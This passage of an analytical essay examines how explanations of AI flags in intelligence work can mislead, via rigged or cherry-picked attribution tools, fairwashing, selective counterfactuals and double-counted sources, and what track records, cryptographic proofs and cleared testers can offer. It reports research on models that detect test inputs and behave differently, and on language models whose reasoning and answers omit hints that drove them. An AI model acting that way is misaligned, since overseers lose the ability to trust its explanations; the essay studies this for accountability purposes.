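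An official can also mislead readers by passing on explanations from a rigged or carefully chosen tool. Research on this mostly concerns companies that want to hide discrimination, but an agency could use the same techniques to hide a source.

The attribution tools LIME and SHAP vary the inputs of a case and record how the model responds, but many of the variations look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building a model that included a detector for the artificial cases. It applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to anything that looked artificial, so the tools could attribute its decisions to harmless inputs. A fuel-plant model built this way would use intercepted traffic to judge real buildings but ignore it in LIME's artificial cases. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one that *SHLIME*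 (2025) proposes.

Fairwashing leaves the model alone and rigs the explanation. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced an algorithm, LaundryML, that searches through many short lists of if-then rules for one that looks fair and also agrees closely with the model. Researchers call this agreement fidelity:

fidelity = cases where the rules and the model give the same answer ÷ all cases.

If buildings with suspicious traffic also tend to be hot, a rule about heat alone might match the fuel-plant model on 95 buildings out of 100. Its fidelity would be 95 per cent, although it omits traffic, which the model uses for every building. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such rules could also justify later decisions outside the group of cases they were built to explain, and could carry over to other models. They concluded that misleading explanations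 of this kind would be difficult to detect in practice.

A counterfactual can be true and still mislead, because most outputs have several and an explanation may give only one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that he would have received the loan if his income were twice as high, but not that he would also have received it if he belonged to the favoured group. For the fuel plant, "the flag would lift if heat fell to 0.6" is as true as the counterfactual about traffic, but a reader who sees only the first will probably think that heat was all that mattered.

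Officials can also choose between explanation tools, so an agency could run five and release the result that revealed least about its intercepts. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed said they had encountered explanations that disagreed. In an online study, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either settled such disagreements arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. Agreement between tools doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, because *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the tools agree more.

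A language model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer without anyone planning the omission. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, as few as 25 per cent of these traces mentioned the hint for some types of hint.

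The final answer can leave out even more than the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two, and three of the models it tested almost never mentioned the hint in their answers:

| Model | Traces that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

If an intelligence model behaved like this, it might rely on an intercept report but mention only a satellite image in its answer. An analyst who saw only the answer would then unknowingly pass on a substitute for the real reason.

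Giving her the trace would help, but perhaps not enough. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written a word, the probes could predict its use of a hint as accurately as a language model that had read the entire trace. An agency could build such probes for a model it runs on its own computers, but probably not for one it only rents access to.

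All these rates are rough. In *Lie to Me*, overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent according to one automatic judge and 82.6 per cent according to another. A planted hint is also much easier to look for than whatever influences a model reading hundreds of real reports.

### One source that looks like two

Sanitization can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose an analyst writes that "other reporting" links the building to missile fuel, and a second agency writes that "a source with access" says the same. Both describe the same intercept, but a customer who reads both reports will probably think they confirm each other.

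The error can be large. Suppose the customer starts with a 30 per cent chance that the building is a fuel plant, or odds of 3 to 7, and that the intercept is four times as likely if the building is a plant as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63 per cent. If she counts the second report as independent, she multiplies by four again and gets 48 to 7, or 87 per cent. She has moved from "likely" to "very likely" in ICD 203's terms without any new evidence.

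A model makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. The AI flag draws on the thermal image and the intercepts, which the version for allies calls "other reporting." A reader who adds the flag to those two sources counts them twice, so the analyst should state that the flag is not separate evidence.

In 1943 the Soviet Union received Ultra through two channels. According to Hinsley, Britain sent Moscow summaries attributed to senior German officers passing news through Switzerland. Around the time of the battle of Kursk, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was also sending decrypts through the embassy in London, and neither he nor the British knew about the other's channel. Moscow could have mistaken the summaries and the decrypts for independent sources that confirmed each other. Hinsley thought the Soviets must have realized the summaries came from decrypts, because the agent's material was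 undisguised. If the agent had also used a cover story, they would have been much less likely to notice.

An agency could prevent double counting by telling a customer when two reports share a source, but only if she already has both. This is safer than printing a random code number for each source on every report that uses it, because anyone who collected the reports could sort them by source and work out what each source had access to.

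### Rules that might help

The Inspector General's report on the DEA shows what the modest rule of marking omissions can achieve. The 2019 public version had visible redactions, and the office stated in the opening notice that it disagreed with some of them. Congressional committees had the full text and questioned whether the hidden passages about Hemisphere were sensitive. In March 2025 the office released many of those passages. The Intercept (2025) reported that they showed people had raised legal questions about the program at least four times, starting with a DEA supervisor in 2007. Marking the omissions didn't prevent excessive secrecy, and the correction took six years, but if someone had rewritten the passages without marking what was removed, readers outside the committees would not have known that anything was missing.

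A mark is more useful if it also shows how much is missing. For the fuel plant, the agency could add, "The released evidence would not have been enough to raise the flag." This would stop readers from relying too heavily on the purchases. The agency could print the same warning on every report to avoid alerting the owner to the hidden evidence, but readers would soon learn to ignore it.

An absolute ban on substituted reasons would rule out the Mediterranean flights, and few people would want that. A narrower rule would forbid substituted reasons in anything written for people who must act on a judgment or review it. The rule should also cover public statements, because an agency can't deceive the plant's owner through a newspaper without deceiving its other readers too. If the true reason is too sensitive to share, the agency can do as Churchill did and give no reason.

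The ban would also have to cover true statements chosen to mislead. Officials could write that the model flagged a building "because of" an input only if that input made a real difference, and call other evidence "consistent with" the judgment. The rules could also require them to choose their explanation tool before seeing any results, and to name it. This would make it harder to pick whichever tool gives a convenient answer, but it would not reveal whether a model has a hidden mechanism for detecting tests.

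To check whether a sanitized explanation is misleading, a reviewer needs a full record of the exact model version, the inputs, the score, the complete explanation and every version of it that the agency released. She can then rerun the model herself. Suppose the agency says publicly that the model flagged a building because of purchases. If the flag stays when she sets purchases to zero but lifts when she sets traffic to zero, the public explanation is wrong. She should also remove inputs in combination, because when either of two inputs is enough to raise a flag, removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Where possible, she should compare real buildings, since a rigged model may detect artificial ones and respond differently.

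A record is useful only if someone independent can read it in time. The DEA had its search results but, according to its training materials, kept them from prosecutors. Historians used the Ultra records to work out what British commanders had known and when, but those records only started to become available in the 1970s, about three decades after the cover stories were used.

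## What can be offered in place of reasons?

A customer who isn't allowed to know why the model flagged a building can still ask how often its flags are right. The agency could show her test results, a mathematical proof that the model followed its own rule, or an assessment by an outside tester with the right clearance. Any of these might help her decide how much to trust a flag, but test results in particular are easy to misread.

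### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a region has 10,000 industrial sites, and 10 of them are missile-fuel plants. The model detects 90 per cent of the plants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel plants | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other sites | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only nine of the 109 or so flags are right, which is about 8 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single flagged site:

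P(plant, given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083.

The 0.001 is the base rate, the share of all sites that are plants. It is so low that even a small error rate on the other sites produces far more flags than the plants do.

The agency could truthfully call this model 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 9,899 of the 10,000 sites correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate. A customer who heard only the 99 per cent figure would probably, and wrongly, expect nearly every flag to be right.

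The flags are still valuable to an analyst, who can find nine of the ten plants by checking 109 sites instead of 10,000. They are much less useful to someone who has to act on a single flag without further checks. In ICD 203's terms, a flagged site, with an 8 per cent chance of being a plant, is "very unlikely" to be one. To call it "likely", an analyst would need other evidence, independent of the model's inputs, that was nearly 14 times as probable if the site was a plant as if it wasn't.

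The customer therefore needs to know what share of the model's flags are right, and for which group of sites. If analysts had first narrowed the search to 100 suspicious sites that included all ten plants, the same model would have flagged nine plants and about one other site, so about 90 per cent of its flags would have been right.

### What calibration adds

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often it turns out to be right. If a well-calibrated model gives many sites a 10 per cent chance of being fuel plants, about one in ten of them will be. To turn the fuel-plant model's score of 0.75 into a probability, the agency could look up 200 past buildings that scored between 0.7 and 0.8. If 20 of them were plants, it could tell customers that a building with a score in that range has about a 10 per cent chance of being one.

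A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, a model that gave every site in the region a 0.1 per cent chance would be exactly right on average if that were the true overall rate, but nobody could use it to choose which site to inspect.

An average can also be wrong for the case at hand. Suppose 50 of those 200 past buildings were glassworks or brick kilns, which run hot for innocent reasons, and only one of the 50 was a plant. The chance for buildings like these is then 2 per cent, while for the other 150 it is nearly 13. An old survey lists the suspected plant as a glassworks, so 10 per cent is probably much too high. But a customer would think to ask for the lower figure only if she knew that the AI had flagged the building because of its heat. She may therefore need some of the reasons even to use a track record properly.

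### When past results are a poor guide

Test results for rare things are imprecise. If the model detects nine of ten known plants in a test, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100. Measuring a rate of about 90 per cent to within five percentage points would take roughly 140 plants, which is probably more than the agency has ever confirmed.

The known plants may be easier to detect than the rest, since someone has already found them. A model could find nearly all of them and still miss most of the undiscovered plants, and the test would not reveal this. False alarms are easier to measure because analysts can investigate the flagged sites, although investigation may not settle every case.

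A model can also become less accurate as conditions change. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter et al., 2024) cites research which found that 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time, as new data diverged from their training data. The owner of a fuel plant can cause such a change deliberately. If the owners of three of the ten plants learned to hide the plants' heat and the model missed all three, the detection rate would fall from 90 to 63 per cent. But the number of flags would drop only from about 109 to 106, so the agency would probably not notice.

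NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, has announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. The institute presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Monitoring would help the agency with false alarms and faulty sensors, but the agency can't count plants it doesn't know about.

### A detection rate also helps the target

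Courts have let agencies withhold detection rates for airport explosive detectors, and a government with plants to hide could exploit a model's detection rate. If it knows that the model detects 90 per cent of plants, each independently of the others, it can calculate that building seven small plants would give it a better-than-even chance of keeping at least one secret. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, a single plant would have an even chance of staying secret.

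Detailed detection rates are riskier to share than overall rates. A customer would like to know that the model detects 95 per cent of plants in open country but only 40 per cent of those inside large factories, but the same figures would help someone choose where to build a plant that the model is likely to miss.

The share of flags that are right is safer to release, and the customer needs it most. A share of 8 per cent is compatible with almost any detection rate, so on its own it doesn't reveal how easy it would be to escape detection. But the agency would have to keep the number of flags secret, because a government that owned all ten plants and learned that 8 per cent of 109 flags were right could work out that the model had found nine of them.

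### What officials asked for

The best public evidence on what customers want is the British study by Hughes and colleagues from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers and senior officials, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and other officials, alone or in groups. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a made-up election threat, using invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

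The officials examined AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could understand. A minority asked about the system's past use, its test results or its training. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They would use such intelligence to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. That is about the right use for a flag with an 8 per cent chance of being correct.

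More technical detail did not help everyone. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said they knew too little about AI to feel comfortable making a decision. The group considered an expert in the room essential. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended that reports stay readable for non-specialists, with technical annexes on request and short expert briefings before major decisions.

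They also proposed that analysts reduce a model's technical measurements to accuracy and consistency over time, then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the probability and confidence wording in the final report. A single rating would suit a busy minister, but it could hide the base-rate problem. The fuel-plant model would score the same for accuracy and consistency in a region with 10 plants as in one with 1,000, but its flags would be right more often in the second region, at about 91 per cent.

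The exercise was not a controlled experiment comparing officials who received test results with officials who received explanations, so it can't show which leads to better decisions. The officials knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behavior. Hughes and colleagues also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar. If that has happened since the exercise took place in January 2024, it doesn't mean the models deserve more trust.

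American researchers have identified the same gap. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) reports that it is still unclear how analysts use information about the uncertainty of an expert system's answers, or how much that information affects their reliance on the system, and proposes research to find out. There seems to be no published experiment in which intelligence customers weighed a model's confidence, its test results and its explanations against one another.

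### Proving that the model followed its rule

A customer can't tell from a good test record whether a particular flag came from the model that passed the test. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar worry among airline passengers, who might wonder whether an official had singled them out even if the government published its rule for choosing whom to search. The paper proposes that authorities use cryptography to prove that they applied the same rules to every case, a property it calls procedural regularity. In a talk of the same title, Kroll claimed that such proofs can work even if all or part of the policy stays secret.

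The method begins with a commitment, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. The agency puts the model's weights and threshold into a file and runs a program that turns the file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret. Nobody can recover the file from the fingerprint, and the agency can't later produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

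The file must also include a long random number, or an outsider could guess the contents. If he knew that the three weights were positive multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, he would have only 36 possible sets to try. With nine possible thresholds, that makes 324 files, and he could fingerprint them all in an instant and look for a match.

A cleared reviewer can open the envelope and check that the agency used the committed weights. For everyone else, the agency needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to a friend, who tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only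 guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Her correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red. Modern systems replace the repeated questions with a short file that a computer can check.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. Its example is a bank that won't reveal its lending model and might explain a refusal with a different, more innocent-looking model. The bank first commits to the model's weights and to a random number. A customer then submits her details with a random number of her own. LIME uses the sum of the two numbers to generate its artificial variations of her case, so neither side can choose variations that suit it. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof that it calculated both correctly from the committed weights.

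ExpProof hides only the model's weights, so an agency would have to change the design. The customer supplies the input and sees the explanation, and the model's type and size are public. For the fuel plant, the agency would also need to commit to the three readings when they arrive and prove a narrower statement.

| | *ExpProof* | A possible version for the fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Weights and the bank's random number | Weights and threshold, then the readings before scoring |
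| Proved | The decision and explanation follow from those weights | The score is above the threshold |
| Hidden | Weights | Weights, threshold and readings |
| Visible to the reader | Input, decision, explanation and type of model | The flag and the general form of the rule |

The customer in the last column learns only that the agency didn't change the rule or the readings to produce the flag, not why the model flagged the building. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* makes a related proposal for government access to encrypted data. The government would keep tamper-proof records that it couldn't back-date, and the public could check that the records complied with the rules even if both the records and the rules were secret.

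ExpProof is practical for very small models. Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks with two layers of 16 units (fewer than 1,000 weights) and random forests of five or six decision trees. The models had 14 to 23 inputs, and LIME used 300 variations of each case. The times below are averages on a server with 64 processors, without deliberately splitting the work among them.

| Model and method | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
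|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME first looks for a nearby case in which the model's answer changes, then explains that case. This avoids empty explanations for clear-cut cases, where every variation of the input gets the same answer.

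An agency could produce proofs for 200 flags in about four hours, at 1.17 minutes each. But each proof has to cover the model's answers to all 300 variations, so the computation required rises quickly with the size of the model. These results don't show that anyone could do the same for an image or language model with billions of weights. Rounding the weights so that the proof software could handle them also reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1 per cent.

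### What such a proof cannot show

A flag can be wrong even when its proof is valid. If the thermal sensor was faulty, the agency has committed to a wrong heat reading, and the proof will confirm only that the model processed that reading correctly. The rule itself could also be foolish. A model that flagged every building with a red roof would pass if the agency had committed to that rule and applied it consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee that the rule is good policy.

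ExpProof also guarantees only that LIME ran correctly, and LIME's explanations can be unfaithful. An agency that committed to a model like the one Slack and colleagues built, which gave innocuous outputs on LIME's artificial cases, could produce a valid proof for every misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this kind of manipulation, in which the model itself is corrupt, and that preventing it would require a proof of how the owner trained the model.

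Such proofs exist, but training involves far more calculation than a single decision. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the computation needed to produce the type of proof that is shortest and quickest to check remains "prohibitively high", and researchers are combining it with a type that needs less. Even a complete proof of training would show only that the agency had followed the stated procedure on the committed data. The proof would still be valid if the agency had mislabelled a glassworks as a fuel plant in that data.

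The agency could also get around the system by committing to several models and using whichever flagged the building it already suspected, or by adding a building to the list by hand and issuing no proof. To prevent this, it would have to publish only one commitment for each period and purpose. Customers would also have to reject flags without a proof, which they can't do if they aren't told that a model was involved.

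### Testing by someone with clearance

A tester with full clearance can examine what a proof leaves out. She can check the labels in the training data, compare the sensor readings with the original images, and run the model on buildings that weren't in its training data. She could then tell a customs official in one unclassified sentence how many flags turned out to be right in regions like his. He would be trusting her instead of the agency, which is an improvement only if she is independent. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general, opposing the acceptance of AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

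The test cases should be new to the developers as well as to the model. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a program on this principle in July 2026, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Each confirmed plant that an intelligence agency reserves for testing can't be used for training. The tester also relies on the agency's knowledge of which sites are plants, so she, like the agency, can't count undiscovered ones. But she can alter the readings of known plants to imitate an owner who hides a plant's heat, and measure how many the model then misses.

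Britain had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI in government when Hughes and colleagues wrote. They recommended a formal accreditation program that would set a baseline for robustness, security and transparency and record each system's known biases. Each agency would then judge whether an accredited system suited a particular task. This division makes sense because a model that works well on desert sites may be poor at finding plants in cities.

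NSPM-11, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", and none seem to be public so far. The memorandum also called for a secure computing plan that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

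The memorandum's definitions suggest what the methods should cover. To test reliability, testers would measure detection and false alarms on ordinary sites and state how common plants were among those sites. To test robustness, they should include disguised plants. The order does not require them to report calibration or the share of flags that are right, or to give customers any results.

It also does not require an outside tester. The NSA collects intelligence, and its director helps write the methods for testing the models that intelligence agencies use. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing companies' models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

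Tests of companies' models may not measure what the customer needs to know anyway. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes the classified evaluations that the previous memorandum ordered to measure whether advanced models could help someone create chemical or biological threats. A model that passed such a test could still be very bad at recognizing a fuel plant.

A test result applies only to the version the tester examined. NSPM-11 is meant to stop companies from altering a system without approval, but an approved update can also change which buildings a model flags. With a commitment, the tester could record the fingerprint of the version she tested, and the agency could attach to each later flag a proof that it came from that version. After an update, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the agency would have to ask her to test the model again.

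## What can foreign partners be told?

A foreign service can rarely send its own cleared tester into an American agency, so what it learns about a flag depends on what the agency decides to share. The agency may have to ask other countries before it shares.

### The rules for sharing

The main American directive is ICD 403, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. It dates from March 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and became public in October 2015. Agencies may share intelligence with foreign governments only if the law allows it, it is clearly in the national interest, and they can identify a benefit to the United States. They should normally share it for a specific purpose and a limited time.

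ICD 403 distinguishes disclosure, showing intelligence to a foreign official, from release, giving the official a copy to keep. A partner's analyst who sees the fuel plant's table of contributions for ten minutes can't easily store it with a hundred others and work out the model's weights, but disclosure also prevents him from taking the table home to compare with his own files.

The markings on a report determine who can approve its release. If it is marked REL TO with the partner's country listed, the originating agency has already agreed. If it is marked RELIDO, a trained disclosure officer at another agency that holds the report can decide. Reports written since June 28, 2010 with no control marking are treated the same way. For more restricted reports, the officer must ask the originator, under much the same procedure and seven-day deadline as for a tearline.

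Only government officials may decide what foreign partners can be told. An agency therefore can't let a model or a contractor choose which explanation a partner receives, though software could presumably apply a choice an official had already made.

Agencies that produce intelligence keep some control over it after sharing it abroad. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the recipient must be likely to protect the material about as well as the United States would, and must not pass it on or use it for another purpose without the originating agency's approval. The same guidance forbids American agencies to release what another government gave them unless that government consents. Intelligence services usually call this the third-party rule. It encourages sharing because a service that shares a secret knows it can still stop the recipient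 from passing it on.

### How many countries have to agree?

The third-party rule is simple to apply to a report from one country, but a model can combine data from several. Suppose an American satellite took the thermal image of the suspected fuel plant, Country A intercepted the traffic, and Country B supplied the purchase records. A fourth country asks why the model flagged the building.

| What the fourth country would learn | Who would probably have to agree |
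|---|---|
| The building has a hot exhaust stack | The American agency that took the image |
| The owner's purchases match fuel production weakly | Country B |
| The building scored 0.75 | The American agency, A and B |
| The flag would lift if heat fell to 0.6 | The American agency, A and B |
| The building resembles three known plants | Whoever identified those three plants |

The score of 0.75 and the counterfactual about heat both draw on all three countries' data. The ODNI criteria don't specify whether a score computed partly from A's intercepts counts as A's intelligence. A careful official would probably assume it does, because the criteria also restrict releases that reveal certain collection activities "by inference".

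Each extra consent makes a full explanation less likely. If an explanation needs four consents and each owner agrees four times in five, independently of the others, all four will agree only 41 per cent of the time. The seven-day deadline doesn't bind foreign services. Telling a partner that consent is needed can also reveal a source. If the American official says he must check with Country A, the fourth country learns that A has a source on the building.

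Training data is harder still, because if six countries supplied some of the 2,000 buildings used to train the model, nobody can say which country its weight of 0.3 for traffic came from. When partners hand over data, they could agree whether it may be used to train a model and who may read the model's outputs and explanations. That would avoid thousands of separate requests, but the agency might have to retrain the model if a country later withdrew its consent.

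Two kinds of partner raise special difficulties. One is the country where the building stands. Its officials could visit the site and look for a glassworks, so they are the best people to check the flag. Yet the ODNI criteria generally bar agencies from giving a country intelligence about its own territory, unless the country helped produce it or asked for it, or the benefit to the United States is clear and overriding. The other is a partner that supplied some of the evidence. If the agency doesn't tell Country B that its purchase records contributed to the flag, B may take the flag as independent confirmation of those records.

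### Curveball

The most damaging public example of a partner sharing intelligence without explaining it involved a human source rather than an AI model. In November 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom the Americans codenamed Curveball, flew to Munich and applied for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had helped to build germ-weapon factories on lorries.

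The BND questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001, usually through an Arabic translator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The BND sent summaries in German to a team from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The team translated them into English and wrote its own summaries, and the DIA circulated almost 100 reports. The BND refused to give the CIA the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive.

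The BND also refused to let Americans question Curveball, saying that he spoke no English and hated Americans. An American doctor who met him in May 2000, posing as a German, noticed that he spoke excellent English. His mother later told investigators that he loved Americans. Kundnani (2011), citing a book by the journalist Bob Drogin, gives a less flattering reason for the refusal. Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment, and a senior official panicked because German companies had earlier been involved in chemical weapons production. If so, the BND was protecting Germany's reputation as well as its source.

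The DIA did not try to check whether the source known as Curveball was telling the truth. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the president, found that the DIA's human-intelligence branch considered itself a mere "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who could judge only whether his story was plausible. It was detailed and technically workable, and it matched what they already believed about Iraq. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his designs were feasible. The estimate attributed its judgment on the mobile factories to multiple sources, although the others had supplied one report each and the DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator.

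There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In April 2002 another foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that parts of his behavior were typical of fabricators, though it also thought much of his reporting was true. That autumn a BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. He added that his service would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment.

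On December 20, 2002, the BND again refused to let the Americans question him, but it agreed that the United States could use his claims publicly, "with the expectation of source protection".

Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the account at the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. According to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he attributed it to an "eye witness", a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and was present when an accident killed 12 technicians. He said that other sources had corroborated the account and that the man was hiding "in another country". He didn't name the country, Germany, whose foreign minister was chairing the meeting.

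Five senior BND officials later told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them, and had only heard rumours of the accident. The WMD Commission, which didn't interview the Germans, wrote that he had claimed to be present at the accident. The Americans could not reliably settle the point because they had only summaries of translated summaries.

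The BND officer who supervised the case watched the speech on television. He assumed the Americans had much more evidence from satellites and other sources, since they had repeatedly told the BND that three or four sources supported Curveball. The CIA's analysts, meanwhile, were reassured that the BND officially stood by Curveball, so each service was relying partly on the other's confidence.

Three days after the speech, UN inspectors spent three and a half hours at the warehouse where Curveball said he had worked. Their samples showed no trace of germ weapons, and a solid wall blocked the entrances he had described. On March 7, two weeks before the invasion began, the chief inspector told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile factories.

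The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004. The interviewer showed him satellite images of the wall, which he couldn't explain, and concluded after a week that Curveball was lying. In 2011 Janabi told the Guardian that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein, according to a copy of its report at Common Dreams (2011).

A week of direct questioning in 2002 might therefore have kept the claim out of Powell's speech. But the WMD Commission mainly blamed the analysts' assumptions rather than the BND's refusal, and said that CIA leaders should have pushed harder for access even if it damaged relations with their partner. It also found that nobody told Powell about the CIA's internal doubts. Who knew of those doubts is still disputed. McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote that even after the speech nobody told him or the director that the material was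 unreliable. The BND also had good reason to be cautious, because CIA officers themselves warned that Iraq would kill Curveball's family if his identity came out.

An ally that receives a flag without reasons is in much the same position as those analysts. It can check whether the flag is plausible, but a hot glassworks can plausibly be mistaken for a fuel plant. In autumn 2002 the BND at least let the CIA send written questions for Curveball. An agency could likewise accept written questions about a model, and tell a partner whether the model would still raise a flag without a certain input. For the fuel plant, it could say that the flag doesn't depend on the purchases.

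### What allies were shown before February 2022

Nineteen years after Powell's speech, the United States again asked its allies to accept an alarming claim that rested on secret sources, and this time the claim was right. From late 2021, American officials chose findings about Russia's plans for Ukraine and had the agencies rewrite them at lower classifications, which some officials called strategic downgrading. They briefed allied governments privately and gave the public a shorter version.

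The public version was unusually specific. *Open Secrets*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes a stream of detailed findings on subjects from troop movements to the false-flag attacks Russia would use as an excuse to invade. In December 2021, officials released satellite pictures and an estimate that Russia was planning to use up to 175,000 troops. In early February 2022, they said Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for the evidence, he said he had just given it.

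The allies mostly agreed about the troops, which were visible in commercial satellite images, but disagreed about what Vladimir Putin intended to do with them. French and German officials doubted until very late that he would order a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, then the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be monstrous and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's BND was in Kyiv when the attack began. Ukraine's leaders also played down the warnings. Some Europeans remembered Iraq and were reluctant to accept American conclusions without seeing the intelligence behind them.

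Their doubts were reasonable given what they could check. If a large build-up is about as likely before a bluff as before an invasion, pictures of it don't help predict which is coming. The better evidence of Putin's intentions came from sources that Washington protected. The troops are like the heat in the fuel-plant case, and the evidence of intent is like the intercepts.

War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* describes an earlier case where a partial explanation was enough. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American ambassador showed photographs from U-2 spy planes to the UN. The world learned only later that Washington was also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer. The photographs were persuasive without revealing him as a source because the dispute was about whether the missiles existed, and people could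 see them in the photographs.

By most accounts, the 2022 disclosures worked. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* cites research finding that they didn't prevent the invasion but undermined Russia's justifications for it and strengthened Western support for Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, examines public disclosure as a tool of strategic messaging in information warfare. But a message can succeed even if its audience can't check it, and the invasion itself did more than any briefing to convince the last doubters. The American agencies that correctly predicted the invasion also expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly, so an ally that simply trusted them would have been wrong about what followed.

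### Sending inspectors to look

A government that won't explain its suspicions to an ally can instead pass them to international inspectors, who need few reasons because they can visit the site. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, describes how well this worked in Iraq in the 1990s. The American, British, French, German and other governments freely told inspectors where to look and what to look for, and the inspectors found and destroyed the weapons programs.

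Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose another country's violations but hold back for fear of revealing their sources and methods. An international organization can ease the problem if it can analyze the intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely. According to a summary of their results, states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell. That decline may be hard to attribute to secrecy alone, since the IAEA's inspection powers also grew in the 1990s.

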